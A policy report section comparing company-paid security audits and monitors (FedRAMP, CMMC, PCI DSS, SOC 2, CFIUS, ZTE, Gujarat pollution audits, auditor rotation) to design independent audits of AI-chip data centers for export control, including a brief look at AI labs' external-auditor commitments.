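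## Security assessors and monitors paid by the company they check

Several US security programs resemble data-center audits more closely than bond ratings do. In each, someone checks a company's security, and the company needs a good result to win or keep business. The company nearly always pays for the check, but the programs differ in who picks the assessor, who gets the report and whether anyone repeats the work.

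### Cloud services for US agencies

A company that wants to sell cloud computing to US agencies normally needs approval under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. The company chooses an accredited assessor and, as the investigative news outlet ProPublica points out, hires and pays it directly. The assessor tests the service and recommends for or against approval. Its report goes to the government with the company's application. FedRAMP staff review the report and can discipline the assessor.

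The best-documented failure concerns GCC High, a version of Microsoft's cloud for sensitive government data. ProPublica reported that two assessors recommended it although they hadn't been able to examine it fully. Kiteworks, a software vendor, names them as Coalfire and Kratos in its retelling of the investigation, *The Federal Government Just Told You Its Cloud Security Process Is Broken*. In 2020 both firms told FedRAMP privately that they couldn't get the information for a full evaluation, but they didn't say so in their official reports. FedRAMP eventually put Kratos on a corrective action plan for not pushing back hard enough against Microsoft.

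The two firms' behavior largely fits the economic argument. They wanted to keep their client but feared the regulator, so they were frank only where the client couldn't see it. FedRAMP therefore knew about the problems. In late 2024 its own reviewers also reached a damning verdict on GCC High, but ProPublica found that FedRAMP authorized the product anyway. Agencies were already using it, so a refusal would have been disruptive. Microsoft's fees may explain the firms' soft reports, but not the government's decision. BIS could face the same problem with a data center whose chips are already running.

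Another case involved almost the same question as an export audit, namely who can reach the machines from a barred country. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems. Americans known as "digital escorts" supervised them, often without the skill to follow the engineers' work. Microsoft's security plan mentioned escorts but not China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered an outside audit at no cost to taxpayers, presumably because Microsoft would pay for it.

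A company's staff can also deceive its assessors. In December 2025, US prosecutors charged a former manager at a government contractor with obstructing FedRAMP assessors in 2020 and 2021. She allegedly hid defects in a cloud product and told colleagues to conceal its true state during tests. If the allegations are true, having someone else pay the assessors would have made no difference, though a surprise visit might have.

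GSA says that FedRAMP now has stronger oversight and accountability. ProPublica is skeptical, because the government has also cut the program back.

### Defense contractors

The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. At Level 2, a contractor must meet 110 security requirements. Some contractors may assess themselves, but others need a certificate from an outside firm. The contractor chooses the firm from an approved list and pays it. The firm enters its results in a Defense Department system, so the contractor doesn't control whether the government sees them. The department scheduled a broad expansion of the certificate requirement for November 10, 2026.

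CMMC addresses the self-review threat by banning assessors from certifying a contractor they helped prepare within the previous three years. A firm can still sell both services, but only to different clients. FedRAMP's record suggests why a clear rule is useful. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had enlisted Kratos to guide it through its first authorizations and to handle the annual assessments afterward. If that guidance included advice on what to build, CMMC would not allow Kratos to do both.

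The ban doesn't remove the incentive to win repeat business, since a certificate lasts three years and the contractor can hire a different firm for the next assessment. The body that accredits CMMC assessors also depends largely on fees from the people and firms it oversees. Government assessors provide a stronger check. They examine each assessment firm's security before it can certify anyone, and they conduct all assessments at Level 3, the highest level. They may also reassess a contractor that already has a Level 2 certificate, and their result overrides the private assessor's.

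CMMC is too new to have much of a record, but a case from the self-assessment system it partly replaces shows what can happen when an assessor reports to the company it assesses. Under that system, contractors start at 110 and subtract one, three or five points for each requirement they don't meet, down to a minimum of −203. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company its score was −142. MORSECORP corrected the figure in June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case, which a whistleblower had brought.

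The consultant presumably billed MORSECORP but still gave it very bad news. The government didn't find out for almost a year because the consultant reported only to the company.

### Card payments and SOC 2 reports

Visa, Mastercard and other card networks require businesses that handle card data to meet a common security standard, PCI DSS. A large retailer typically hires and pays a Qualified Security Assessor to assess it each year, and the report goes to its bank or the card networks. A council that the networks founded approves the assessors, reviews samples of their work and can suspend or remove them.

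Passing an assessment has not always meant that a company was secure. Target, the US retailer, passed in September 2013, and within weeks hackers began stealing data on about 40 million cards. In 2009 a senior Visa executive said that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of its breach. Assessors may have been lenient with these companies, or the companies may have let their security slip after passing. Security flaws are also easier to find after a thief has used them, and the card networks would rather blame a retailer than their own standard.

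The rules are stricter after a breach. The company must hire a forensic investigator from an approved list and can't use the firm that assessed it. The company still pays, but the investigator sends its findings to the card networks and the bank as well as to the company. The networks and banks probably insist on this because they bear much of the cost of fraud. BIS could copy the arrangement for suspected diversion without paying the investigators itself.

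SOC 2 reports give the audited company the most control. In these reports, accountants assess the security of software and cloud companies under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company picks and pays the auditor, and decides which systems and optional topics the audit will cover. It also receives the report and shows it to customers, usually in confidence. Every three years another accounting firm reviews the auditor's work, but the auditor picks and pays that firm.

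In March 2026 an anonymous critic accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 audits, of drafting auditors' conclusions before the auditors had examined the evidence. Delve denied faking compliance and said that independent auditors issued the final reports. The allegation is hard for outsiders to judge, which is a weakness of SOC 2 even if the allegation is false. A customer who holds one report can't see whether hundreds of others have the same wording, but BIS could check export audits for this because it would receive all of them.

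### Monitors that the government approves or appoints

In some national-security cases, the government has more say over who does the checking. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that the Treasury chairs, can allow a foreign takeover of a US company on conditions, such as keeping the new owner away from customer data. Some of these agreements require a third-party monitor. The company usually proposes a candidate and pays the fees, the agencies can object to the choice, and the monitor reports to the agencies. This arrangement is probably the most similar to the security consultant role at KAUST.

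The law governing CFIUS has a safeguard that the other schemes lack. If a company hires an outside monitor, CFIUS must ensure that the monitor owes the company no fiduciary duty, meaning no legal obligation to put the company's interests first. The monitor works for the government even though the company pays it, so it can't cite a duty to the company as an excuse for keeping quiet about problems. The hope of similar work from other companies may still discourage it from reporting them.

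A monitor may serve for as long as the agreement lasts, and many agreements have had no end date. In February 2025 the Trump administration said it would move away from open-ended agreements toward specific steps with deadlines. There is little evidence of results because the agreements are confidential. In 2024 CFIUS disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, then its largest, for failing to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly. CFIUS didn't say whether a monitor had helped find the problem.

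BIS has gone further than CFIUS at least once. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, settled with the US government in 2017 for illegally shipping US technology to Iran. As part of the case, it assured BIS that it had disciplined the employees involved. When BIS asked for details in February 2018, ZTE admitted that it had paid most of them full bonuses. BIS cut ZTE off from US parts in April, which halted much of the company's business.

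ZTE regained access under a new settlement in June 2018. It paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its leadership and accepted a special compliance coordinator for ten years. That August, BIS selected Roscoe Howard, a former US attorney, as the coordinator. ZTE has to pay for the coordinator and a staff of at least six, but the coordinator answers to BIS as well as to ZTE's management. If ZTE breaks the terms, BIS can take the escrow money and restore the ban.

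On paper, this is the strongest of the company-paid arrangements, because ZTE can't choose a lenient coordinator or replace a strict one. It is much harder to tell whether it works, because BIS doesn't publish the coordinator's reports. ZTE has kept its access to US technology, but that could mean either that it has behaved well or that BIS is reluctant to reopen a diplomatic fight. The best evidence comes from before the coordinator arrived, when BIS discovered a false assurance by asking for the details behind it. The arrangement would also be difficult to repeat, since ZTE agreed to it while facing ruin. An operator applying for its first chips has other options, although BIS still controls access to chips the operator badly wants.

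### Audits that stay inside the company

By contrast, the Justice Department's bulk data rule requires independent audits. It restricts transactions that could give China and other countries of concern access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. Companies that engage in these transactions must be audited every year, and the first audit was due by October 2026, according to Charfoos, Reed and colleagues at the law firm Paul Hastings (2026), in *The Approaching Audit and Certification Deadlines Under the Bulk Data Transfer Rule*.

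The department allows a company to use its own staff as auditors, though it warns that internal audits often lack the independence of external ones. It excludes auditors with ties to a country of concern. The company can also reuse an audit done for another purpose if that audit covers the rule's requirements.

The report goes to the company within 60 days of the audit's completion. The company must keep it for at least ten years and produce it if the Justice Department asks, but the department has to know which company to ask. An executive must also certify each year that the compliance program works, which puts a named person at risk if the audit was a sham. For the thousands of firms that may handle such data, this is an easy way to create records for a later investigation. BIS deals with only a small number of large data centers, so it has little reason to accept the same compromise.

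Export audits that companies arrange for themselves already have a poor reputation. In a 2024 inquiry into how US chips reached Russia, an audit official told a Senate subcommittee that audits of chip distributors were "not difficult" and "scripted". In *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub*, Carlson and Huneke warn that foreign adversaries could conclude that such audits are for show. They also doubt the value of customers' written assurances about how they will use products, because smugglers will sign them too. They would focus audits on the riskiest buyers and check companies' claims against independent data. Auditing every distributor each year would create a lot of paperwork but might barely reduce diversion if a few bad actors account for most of it.

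### The auditors that AI companies have promised

In the newest scheme, six companies that build AI models or supply their chips signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026. Each committed to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether its safety controls work. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, according to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that President Trump said AI companies should police themselves.

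In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work.

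Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but is right about the omission. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The accord also doesn't require the auditor to send its report to the government or the public.

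Anthropic has disclosed more about its plans than the accord requires. It is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. An evaluator that has built part of its business on a product has reasons beyond the fee to hope that the product is safe. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, and its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

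A second evaluator, the nonprofit METR, has similar access and will publish its results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Some redaction is unavoidable because a public report on security weaknesses would help thieves. A data-center operator would ask for the same right, and BIS could let it redact the public version but require the full report for itself.

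Evaluators' own independence standards may not fill the gap. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the employment check in the AI Evaluator Forum's guidelines misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The guidelines also can't stop a company from rewarding a favorable report with future access. Job offers could influence data-center auditors too, because few people have the skills and an operator can easily pay more than an audit firm. Brundage and colleagues recommend two safeguards that the accord lacks: cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

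### Why re-inspection matters most

The checked company pays, or is the likely payer, in every scheme in this table:

| Scheme | Who selects the assessor | Who gets the report | Who can recheck the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Company, from a list | Government | FedRAMP staff |
| CMMC Level 2 | Company, from a list | Defense Department | Government assessors |
| Card industry | Company, from a list | Bank or card networks | The networks' council; an investigator after a breach |
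| SOC 2 | Company | Company, then its customers | Another accounting firm |
| CFIUS monitor | Company, with government consent | Government | The monitoring agencies |
| ZTE coordinator | BIS | BIS and ZTE | BIS |
| Bulk data rule | Company, which may use its own staff | Company | Justice Department, if it asks |
| White House accord | Company | Board committee | Nobody specified |

The company pays in nearly all of these schemes, so they can't show how much the source of payment matters. The Single Audit and the history of S&P's ratings are better evidence on that. The schemes do show that a government can have the company pay and still change almost everything else about the arrangement.

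Changing who receives the auditor's report is the easiest reform, and it can matter more than the auditor's honesty. In the earlier example, an operator-paid auditor with good records had a 54 percent chance of finding and reporting a barred customer. If the report goes to the operator instead of directly to BIS, and the operator passes on only one bad finding in five, the chance that BIS learns of the customer falls to about 11 percent. These numbers are invented, but a company can hold back bad findings, as MORSECORP did for 11 months.

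Even with a direct reporting line, the recipient sees only what the auditor chooses to write. Government selection, as with ZTE, removes the reward for leniency toward the client, but an auditor that BIS picked could still be lazy or easy to fool. Only re-inspecting the same racks and records can show that the first report was wrong, whatever the reason. Re-inspection also raises the chance of exposure, which had the most influence on the earlier calculation of when an auditor gains by staying silent. Re-inspection therefore probably matters most, followed by the reporting line and then selection. This ranking rests on a handful of cases and reasoning about incentives, since nobody has compared these schemes directly.

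GCC High is the main reason to doubt that re-inspection works. FedRAMP's staff took a second look at the product, disliked what they saw and approved it anyway. Re-inspection helps only if the agency is in a position to act on a bad result, which is easier before an operator has its chips.

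## Letting someone else choose and pay the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies can no longer choose or pay their auditors. Under the new arrangement, auditors measuring factory pollution were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit. The arrangement also included higher fees and surprise checks on the auditors' work, so the improvement can't be attributed to the change of payer alone.

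### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

In 1995, farmers sued the Gujarat government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by ordering heavily polluting plants to have audits, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board.

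In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) recount that the board, the auditors and the plants all told them the audits were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Judging by the prices, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800 at the time), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and some audits reportedly sold for as little as 10,000.

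### What the experiment changed

The researchers worked with the board and studied all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly moved 233 plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat measurements back-checks.

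In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Late in the experiment, the colleges back-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors, so the researchers could check audits under both systems against independent measurements.

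### What the auditors and the plants did

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but back-checks showed that 59 percent exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. Auditors were apparently making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

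Across all pollutants, the results of Duflo and colleagues imply roughly these rates:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | 44% | 38% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Auditors' figure as a share of the back-checkers' | 35% | 86% |

The last row, which is close to DeAngelo's measure of audit quality, more than doubled.

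In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, readings at the new-system plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. Honest firms moving to the new system therefore does not fully explain the difference.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. A survey about six months after the last audits found their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at a 28 percent drop. The size of the drop is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of it. Capping the top 1 percent of readings nearly halves the estimate.

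The improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This fits the board's record of punishment, since plants at more than ten times the limit faced a closure warning or disconnection from power in over 70 percent of cases, compared with less than 10 percent for plants slightly over it. Similarly, a data-center operator would probably drop a barred customer only if it expected BIS to act on the auditor's report.

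### How much the payer mattered

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test each one alone. Payment itself changed in several ways. The money came from a different source, the amount nearly doubled, and the plant could no longer bargain over it. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plants.

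Auditors reported more pollution at plants under the new system from the first season, so the reforms had an effect before the accuracy bonus existed. When the bonus began, the pollution they reported at those plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump at other plants.

Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks helped by themselves. After the surprise visits to old-system plants began, auditors who had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at those plants, even though the plants still chose and paid them. If that result holds, BIS could improve audits by repeating some of the audit work, even if it changed nothing else.

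Italy provides a better test of whether it matters who chooses the auditor. Mayors there used to pick the accountants who audited their towns' budgets. A 2011 law replaced this with a lottery, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's term expired, between 2012 and 2015. The rules on fees stayed the same, with mayors setting the fee within narrow national limits. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that already had a lottery-assigned auditor with towns still waiting for one.

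After the lottery, the share of auditors who got a second term fell from 57 percent to 1 percent. Towns repaid 9 percent more debt and had 8 percent larger budget surpluses, mainly because they collected over 20 percent more property tax. These financial changes are only indirect evidence that auditors became stricter. But the effects were larger where the last auditor the mayor chose had still been eligible for reappointment, as one would expect if hope of another term had made auditors lenient.

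There is decent evidence for taking away the auditee's choice of auditor, but only weak evidence for central payment by itself. If an operator can't choose the auditor, change the fee or delay the payment, it probably matters much less whether the operator originally provided the money.

### What Gujarat kept

The board approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the court's permission, which it received in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random, and plants have paid a fixed fee. The board did not adopt the back-checks. As of 2019, its officials still reviewed the reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this.

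India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 of the audit reports, from 2017–18 and 2018–19. Its *Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat* found that only six assessed how much pollution the plant released into the air. The reports also weren't public and the board was short of staff, according to Water Today's *CAG dissatisfied with Gujarat pollution panel's functioning*. The CAG didn't test whether the readings were false, so its review doesn't show whether random assignment still makes auditors more honest, but it does suggest that randomly assigned auditors can leave out much of the job if nobody insists on it.

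Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but didn't adopt them. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors and forbid them from checking their own earlier work. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs repeat audits of the riskiest sites and a pooled fund, so that plants don't pay auditors directly.

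### Export auditors that importers would hire

In the most detailed proposal for auditing AI chips, the importer is still the auditor's client. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald's summary of a working paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that BIS accredit private, for-profit auditors. Importers of certain goods would have to hire one, either as a license condition or in return for a license exemption. The auditor would inspect sites at random and report evidence of violations to BIS.

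The argument for private auditors is that BIS has few staff. It has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and each year it makes about 1,500 end-use checks, which are visits to confirm where exported goods are and who uses them. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need 6 to 14 staff to run the program. Accounting firms, inspection companies and manufacturers could all apply to be auditors.

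The summary proposes no specific rules on conflicts of interest, but it would have BIS accredit the auditors, approve their audit plans and penalize those that didn't carry them out. This would help, particularly if the plan specified how many machines to open and which records to collect. But the importer would still choose among competing auditors, as plants did in Gujarat, where the board could also strike off dishonest auditors. A chip manufacturer would be an especially doubtful choice of auditor, since it wants to keep selling chips.

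Competition is meant to make the audits cheaper, and according to the summary, it should also lead auditors to find more efficient methods. In Gujarat, competition pushed the price below the cost of doing the work. An importer that mainly wants a certificate has little reason to pay for a better method of catching diversion, so BIS would need to set a minimum fee or check the work closely.

### Whether $3,000 is enough for an inspection

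By the proposal's estimate, 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, provided that larger sites got more visits. The 840 inspections a year would cost roughly $3,000 each, for a total of about $2.5 million, or $2.50 per chip. The summary gives the cost as 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase value, which implies a price of $50,000 per chip.

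The chance of detecting the diversion depends heavily on the number of sites. If inspectors picked sites at random and every visit to the right site exposed the diversion, 420 visits in six months would give a 95 percent chance of detection with a million chips split equally among about 140 sites, or around 7,100 chips per site. With the same chips spread over 1,000 sites, the chance would be 34 percent.

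Inspectors could also visit the right site and miss the diversion. Suppose an operator has replaced 1 percent of its machines with convincing dummies. An inspector who counts the machines and opens 50 at random has about a 40 percent chance of finding a dummy. With 140 sites, the chance of catching the operator within six months would then be about 70 percent. Opening 300 machines would raise the chance of finding a dummy in a single visit to about 95 percent, but at three minutes per machine, the inspection would take two days.

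The fixed fee in Gujarat came to about $300 a visit, at Indian wages. Hajda and colleagues report an official estimate of 100 hours for a Single Audit of a large recipient of US federal money. At the $45 an hour they use for an accountant's wage, that is $4,500 before overheads or profit.

A local inspector might spend 16 hours visiting a data center and writing the report, which would cost $2,000 at $100 an hour plus $400 for travel. Two specialists who flew in and spent three days each would cost about $10,000, at $150 an hour plus $3,000 for flights and hotels. The $3,000 estimate is therefore realistic for a simple visit by someone nearby but too low for a team that has to fly in.

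Either visit is mainly a location check and wouldn't cover staff screening, network security or remote use. A full security audit would take a team of specialists several weeks. At $250 an hour, four people working for five weeks would cost $200,000.

### Paying for assigned auditors with a levy

BIS could have operators pay a yearly levy on each chip into a common fund, which would then pay auditors chosen by lottery. Using deliberately high costs and 140 sites for every million chips, the levy might look like this:

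| Work | Yearly cost per million chips | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 840 location checks at $10,000 | $8.4 million | $8.40 |
| 140 full audits at $200,000 | $28 million | $28.00 |
| Back-checks of a fifth of this work | $7.3 million | $7.30 |
| Total | $43.7 million | $43.70 |

That is more than 17 times the proposal's estimate, but the yearly cost is still less than 0.1 percent of the price of a $50,000 chip. An operator with 35,000 chips would pay about $1.5 million. Cost is therefore a weak argument against independent auditors at large data centers.

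Audits of small sites are harder to fund. An operator with 500 chips would pay about $22,000, a fraction of what a full audit costs, so larger operators would have to subsidize the audit or BIS would have to accept a lighter check.

BIS might need authority from Congress to collect the levy itself. It could instead require payment into an independently managed account as a condition of the license. Collecting several years of the levy when the chips are sold would stop an operator from withholding money after a bad report. The Franken amendment on credit ratings similarly had the issuer pay but took away its choice of rating agency.

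### Expertise, secrecy and access

A randomly assigned auditor may know little about the site. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when it takes time to learn a client's systems, as it would at a data center. In small Italian towns, most of the improvement came from auditors who were new to municipal work, so familiarity may matter less than incumbents claim. But a newer version of Vannutelli's abstract reports that the effects also grew with auditors' expertise. The lottery should therefore include only firms that BIS has tested.

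There may be very few qualified auditors. If there are only three, each has a one-in-three chance of being assigned any given site, and all three may want consulting work from its operator. To keep them independent, BIS would have to ban all of them from selling other services to licensed operators, which could deter some firms from joining the pool. A higher audit fee would help attract them, and the levy could easily cover it.

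Operators will also worry about showing strangers their security arrangements and customer records. Back-checks bring in a second team, and new assignments spread knowledge of the site further, though random assignment doesn't put more auditors inside a site at once. BIS could require auditors to pass background checks and leave sensitive records on the premises.

An operator should be able to reject an auditor that works for a competitor, for example, but not one it merely dislikes. Italy has a sensible way to handle this when it chooses town auditors by lottery. Three names are drawn for each position, and the town must take the first who is eligible and willing.

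Host states may object more strongly to auditors sent by a US agency than to consultants invited by the operator. BIS can't make a foreign government admit anyone, but it can make access a license condition and treat a refused visit as a failed audit. Otherwise the host state could choose the auditor by refusing visas. If it turned away two strict firms from a pool of three, the lottery would always select the third.

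### Who would run the pool

If BIS, which issued the license, also ran the pool, its officials might be as reluctant as the operator to find violations. Salehi, a lawyer and former inspector general of the US Export-Import Bank, describes an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general that found BIS wasn't effectively monitoring some checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong. BIS agreed to make improvements, but the finding raises doubts about whether it could supervise hundreds of inspections.

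An organization that could suffer from a scandal may still want to find problems before anyone else does. In *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, Palmarozzo (2023) studied a global clothing brand that used four sources of auditors to check working conditions at its suppliers. The brand's own auditors did better audits and recorded more violations. BIS might behave like that brand if it expected diversion to become public eventually, but less so if it thought it could keep it quiet.

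A lottery limits what sympathetic officials can do for operators. Gujarat's software chooses each plant's auditor without input from the auditors or the board, and BIS could use a similar system. Officials could still underpay auditors, ignore their reports or let them skip difficult questions. They could also abolish the lottery. In 2019, Italy's larger towns persuaded the national government to let them choose the heads of their audit committees again.

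Back-checks probably need the most protection, since Gujarat dropped them and they would expose a careless auditor or a complacent regulator. The Commerce Department's inspector general could commission them with a fixed share of the levy and receive the results directly. BIS's licensing officials would then be unable to cancel a back-check or keep its findings to themselves.

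## Replacing the auditor at fixed intervals

A rotation rule limits how long an auditor can keep a client. The operator would still choose and pay its auditor, so BIS wouldn't have to run a lottery or collect a levy. Regulators of company audits have used such rules for decades, but there is little evidence that they make auditors stricter. Rotation rules would also be awkward to apply here, because so few firms can audit data-center security.

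### Partners, firms and tenders

Partner rotation replaces the person who leads the audit, while the firm keeps the client. Firm rotation requires the client to hire a different firm. Mandatory re-tendering only requires the client to invite new bids, and the client may pick the same firm again.

The United States requires audit firms to rotate partners but doesn't limit how long a firm can audit the same company. Under the SEC's independence rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the lead partner on a listed company's audit and the partner who gives the work a second review must leave those roles after five consecutive years. Congress considered a limit for firms after Enron but settled for partner rotation after heavy lobbying by accountants, according to Treasury & Risk's *A new spin for audit* (2011).

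The European Union requires both kinds of rotation for listed companies, banks and insurers. The regulation, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, normally limits a firm to ten years. A member state may shorten that limit. It may also extend it to as much as 20 years if the company holds a public tender when the first limit expires, or 24 years if the company hires two firms at that point to audit it jointly.

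| Who must leave | Longest term | Minimum time away |
|---|---|---|
| US lead and reviewing partners | 5 years | 5 years |
| Other US audit partners | 7 years | 2 years |
| EU key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| EU audit firms | 10 years, or up to 24 with extensions | 4 years |

Accountancy Europe's *Mandatory rotation of auditors* (2022) surveyed 30 European countries and found 13 combinations of these options. The basic limit was ten years in 25 countries, but 15 allowed a ten-year extension after a tender, at least for some companies. Italy and Portugal chose nine years and Bulgaria seven, according to Mazars' *Europe’s new experiment* (2017).

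According to guidance from the EU's committee of audit regulators, CEAOB (2021), a company that chose its auditor through a formal selection procedure doesn't have to repeat it to renew the contract during the first ten years. The incumbent may therefore face no competition for most of that time.

### The PCAOB's 2011 proposal

In August 2011 the PCAOB, the US audit inspector, asked for comments on whether to require companies to change audit firms periodically. In *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*, PCAOB chairman Doty (2011) presented rotation as a way to counter the conflict of interest that arises when the client pays the auditor, but admitted that it would be hard to put into practice.

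The board's announcement, PCAOB (2011), gave arguments for and against a term limit. A limit could free auditors from much of the pressure to please a client and bring a fresh look at the client's accounts. Opponents worried about the cost of switching and about weaker audits in a new auditor's first years with a client. The board asked whether to apply a limit only to the largest companies, or only to auditors who had served more than ten years.

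In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 for a bill that would have forbidden the board to require firm rotation. The bill never became law, but the board dropped the idea after legislators objected, as Tysiac reports in *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU*. The United States therefore never tried firm rotation, and the proposal's defeat is little evidence of whether rotation would have worked.

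### What a shorter contract does to the incentive

The economic case for rotation is that an auditor has less reason to protect a contract that will end soon anyway. In the running example, the audit firm earns $0.5 million a year from an operator, and an omitted violation has a 5 percent chance of exposure:

| Years left on the contract | Value of future profit | Loss needed to deter silence |
|---|---|---|
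| 8 | $2.7 million | $53 million |
| 5 | $1.9 million | $38 million |
| 3 | $1.2 million | $25 million |
| 1 | $0.5 million | $9 million |
| None | $0 | $0 |

Cutting the remaining term from eight years to three more than halves the incentive to stay silent, but $25 million is still 50 times the annual profit. A ten-year limit like the EU's would make no difference to a newly hired firm that expected to stay for eight years, and would matter only as the limit approached.

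Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez make the more basic objection that rotation also shortens the firm's contracts with its other clients, which are what it stands to lose in a scandal. For the specialist firm with five equally valuable operators, silence was profitable unless the chance of exposure was above 25 percent. If every contract has three years left instead of eight, the threshold is still 25 percent, because the gain from silence and the loss from exposure shrink by the same proportion.

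The objection is weaker if the firm would also lose something that doesn't depend on its audit contracts. Suppose losing BIS's approval would cost it $20 million in other business. With eight years left, BIS had to catch about one omission in seven to deter silence, but with three years left, one in 16 would be enough. The objection also fails in a contract's last year, when the firm has no more fees to win from that client but still has years left on its contracts with others.

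The other argument for rotation is that a successor may find what the previous auditor missed or hid. This could matter more than the shorter contract. If the prospect of a successor raised the chance of exposure from 5 to 20 percent, the loss needed to deter a firm with three years left would fall from $25 million to about $6 million.

But a new auditor can report a barred customer without mentioning that the customer was already there under the previous auditor, so BIS would have to ask for that information. It could require each new auditor to recheck part of the previous auditor's last report and send BIS the differences. The new auditor would need the old files, and EU law already requires a departing auditor to hand over all relevant information about the client.

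Rotation also gives companies more chances to shop for a lenient auditor, as Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez point out, citing the law professor John Coffee. An operator that replaces its auditor mid-contract attracts suspicion, but one that has to change every three years can interview several firms each time without explaining why.

### What happened when auditors rotated

According to CPA Practice Advisor, the largest study of partner rotation used the PCAOB's confidential data on 3,300 clients of the six biggest US audit firms, including 2,385 mandatory partner changes between 2008 and 2014. The study, Gipper, Hail and Leuz's *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, found no evidence that audits got worse on average the longer a partner served, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. After a change, the firm spent more hours on the audit and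 charged less for it.

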